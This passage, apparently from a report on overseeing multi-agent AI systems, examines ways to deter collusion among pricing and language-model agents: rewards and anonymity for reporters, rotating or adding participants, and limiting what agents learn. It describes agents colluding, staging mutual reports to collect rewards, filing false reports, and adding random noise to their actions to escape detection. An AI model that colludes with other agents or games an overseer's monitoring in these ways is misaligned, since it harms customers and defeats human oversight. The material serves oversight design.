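The overseer can instead cover what the reporter would lose to retaliation. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing agents, which guarantees the revenue of the first seller to break from collusion if the others retaliate. In the running example, this would raise the reporter's later payoffs from 1 to 3, so reporting would beat silence at every δ, even without a reward. In theory the overseer never has to pay, because agents that foresee reporting don't collude.

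Anonymity can also protect the reporter. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a reporting system for groups of robots and other embodied agents, in which agents put down deposits that they can lose if they collude. A reporter's signature proves that it belongs to the group without revealing which member it is, and it collects its reward through an anonymous account once the overseer has confirmed the collusion. Anonymity doesn't protect a reporter in a pair, because the other agent knows who reported it. According to Cahyono's summary, the deposits reduced collusion. Nobody has yet shown that leniency ends long-running collusion among language-model agents.

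Agents could abuse such a system by staging reports. Two agents who take turns reporting each other earn a combined 5 + B − F a round, compared with 6 if they stay silent, so they gain only if the reward B exceeds the fine F by more than 1. Paying rewards out of the fines prevents this. False reports are harder to deal with because checking them takes the overseer's time. Agents looking for offences also have less time for their own work, and a reward for accusing partners makes honest agents less willing to share information that someone could use against them.

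### Changing who takes part

Rotating partners breaks the most fragile cooperation first, whether that cooperation is useful or harmful. With δ at 0.9, ordinary collusion in the running example survives until the chance of a new partner each round reaches 44%. The two agents that see only whether their weekly release failed need an effective δ of at least 0.714, so their useful cooperation ends at about 21%. Language models in the *CoopEval* experiments also cooperated much less when their partners kept changing.

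Rotation may not restore competition either. In a small pricing experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono replaced one seller in each of the three markets that had settled on collusive prices. This usually disrupted the pattern, but the new sellers opened with prices above the monopoly level, so customers were worse off even though the collusion had ended. In the reviewing game, rotating agents while the rewards continued would move those with the bad habit from pair to pair.

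Adding a participant that does not collude makes collusion less profitable, because it takes customers from the sellers that keep prices high. If this cut the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1.5 and left the others unchanged, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.875. Adding such a participant was the most effective of the three measures Garra tested, but it pushed prices below the competitive benchmark, and sellers may not be able to stay in business at those prices.

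*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) proves limits on how high prices can stay when one participant abandons the collusive strategy for a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed price. Prices can still be high if every seller uses a no-regret algorithm. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a pattern of high prices in which no seller would gain by switching to a single fixed price, and no-regret learning can lead to it. An overseer who adds a competitor should therefore test how it behaves with the existing sellers.

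A working group at the Foresight Institute suggested both turnover and adding agents that promote competition, but warned that measures against collusion could disrupt cooperation that people want. For example, an agent designed to undercut everyone may be useful in a market, but in a team that shares computing time it would take the others' help and give nothing back.

### Controlling what agents learn

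An overseer can limit what agents know about market conditions or about each other. In Wang and Ye's market, where demand varies, theory gives these joint profits per period for sellers that collude as well as they can:

| δ | Sellers know demand | Sellers do not know demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.6 or more | 17 | 16 |

In theory, publishing demand greatly weakens collusion between barely patient sellers, while withholding it only slightly weakens collusion between patient ones. Sellers earn the same profits under both policies when the discount factor δ is about 0.59. But Wang and Ye's Q-learners showed the opposite pattern, so an overseer would need to simulate the algorithms in use before choosing a policy.

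Partial disclosure can be worse than either full disclosure or none. Wang and Ye also simulated an intermediary that always reported high demand correctly but sometimes reported low demand as high, which gave sellers less reason to undercut each other after a "high" report. At the most profitable rate of misreporting, the learners earned more than under full disclosure at every δ. A regulator might therefore worry more about whether an intermediary chooses its reports to benefit sellers than about how much it tells them. Withholding demand also hurts agents that should cooperate, since two software agents need to know which release matters most to divide their effort sensibly.

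Hiding the agents' actions from each other targets punishment more directly. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, changing pseudonyms and delayed or combined reports. If agents learn of a defection k rounds late and their own payoffs don't reveal it sooner, grim trigger sustains collusion only when δ^(k+1) is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, a six-round delay is enough to end collusion. The overseer can still see everything immediately, but the same delay would also end useful cooperation that depends on quick retaliation.

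Adding noise lacks that advantage if the overseer sees the same noisy results, because the noise also slows detection. Suppose a bad result appears 10% of the time when two agents keep to a collusive agreement and 60% of the time when one breaks it. If the overseer reverses a quarter of the reports at random, those figures become 30% and 55%. As with the weekly release, no threat triggered by a bad report can then sustain the agreement at any δ. But if honest agents would also have produced bad results 60% of the time, an overseer using the altered reports would need about 32 rounds to recognise collusion instead of about 6, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection.

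The overseer can avoid this by keeping an accurate private record and giving the agents the altered one, as long as they cannot learn the truth from their own rewards or from each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents could also add noise themselves, varying their actions at random so that their behaviour looks less coordinated. Noise that makes threats useless does not stop collusion that never relied on threats, such as that among the simulated traders that stopped placing large orders after unlucky losses.
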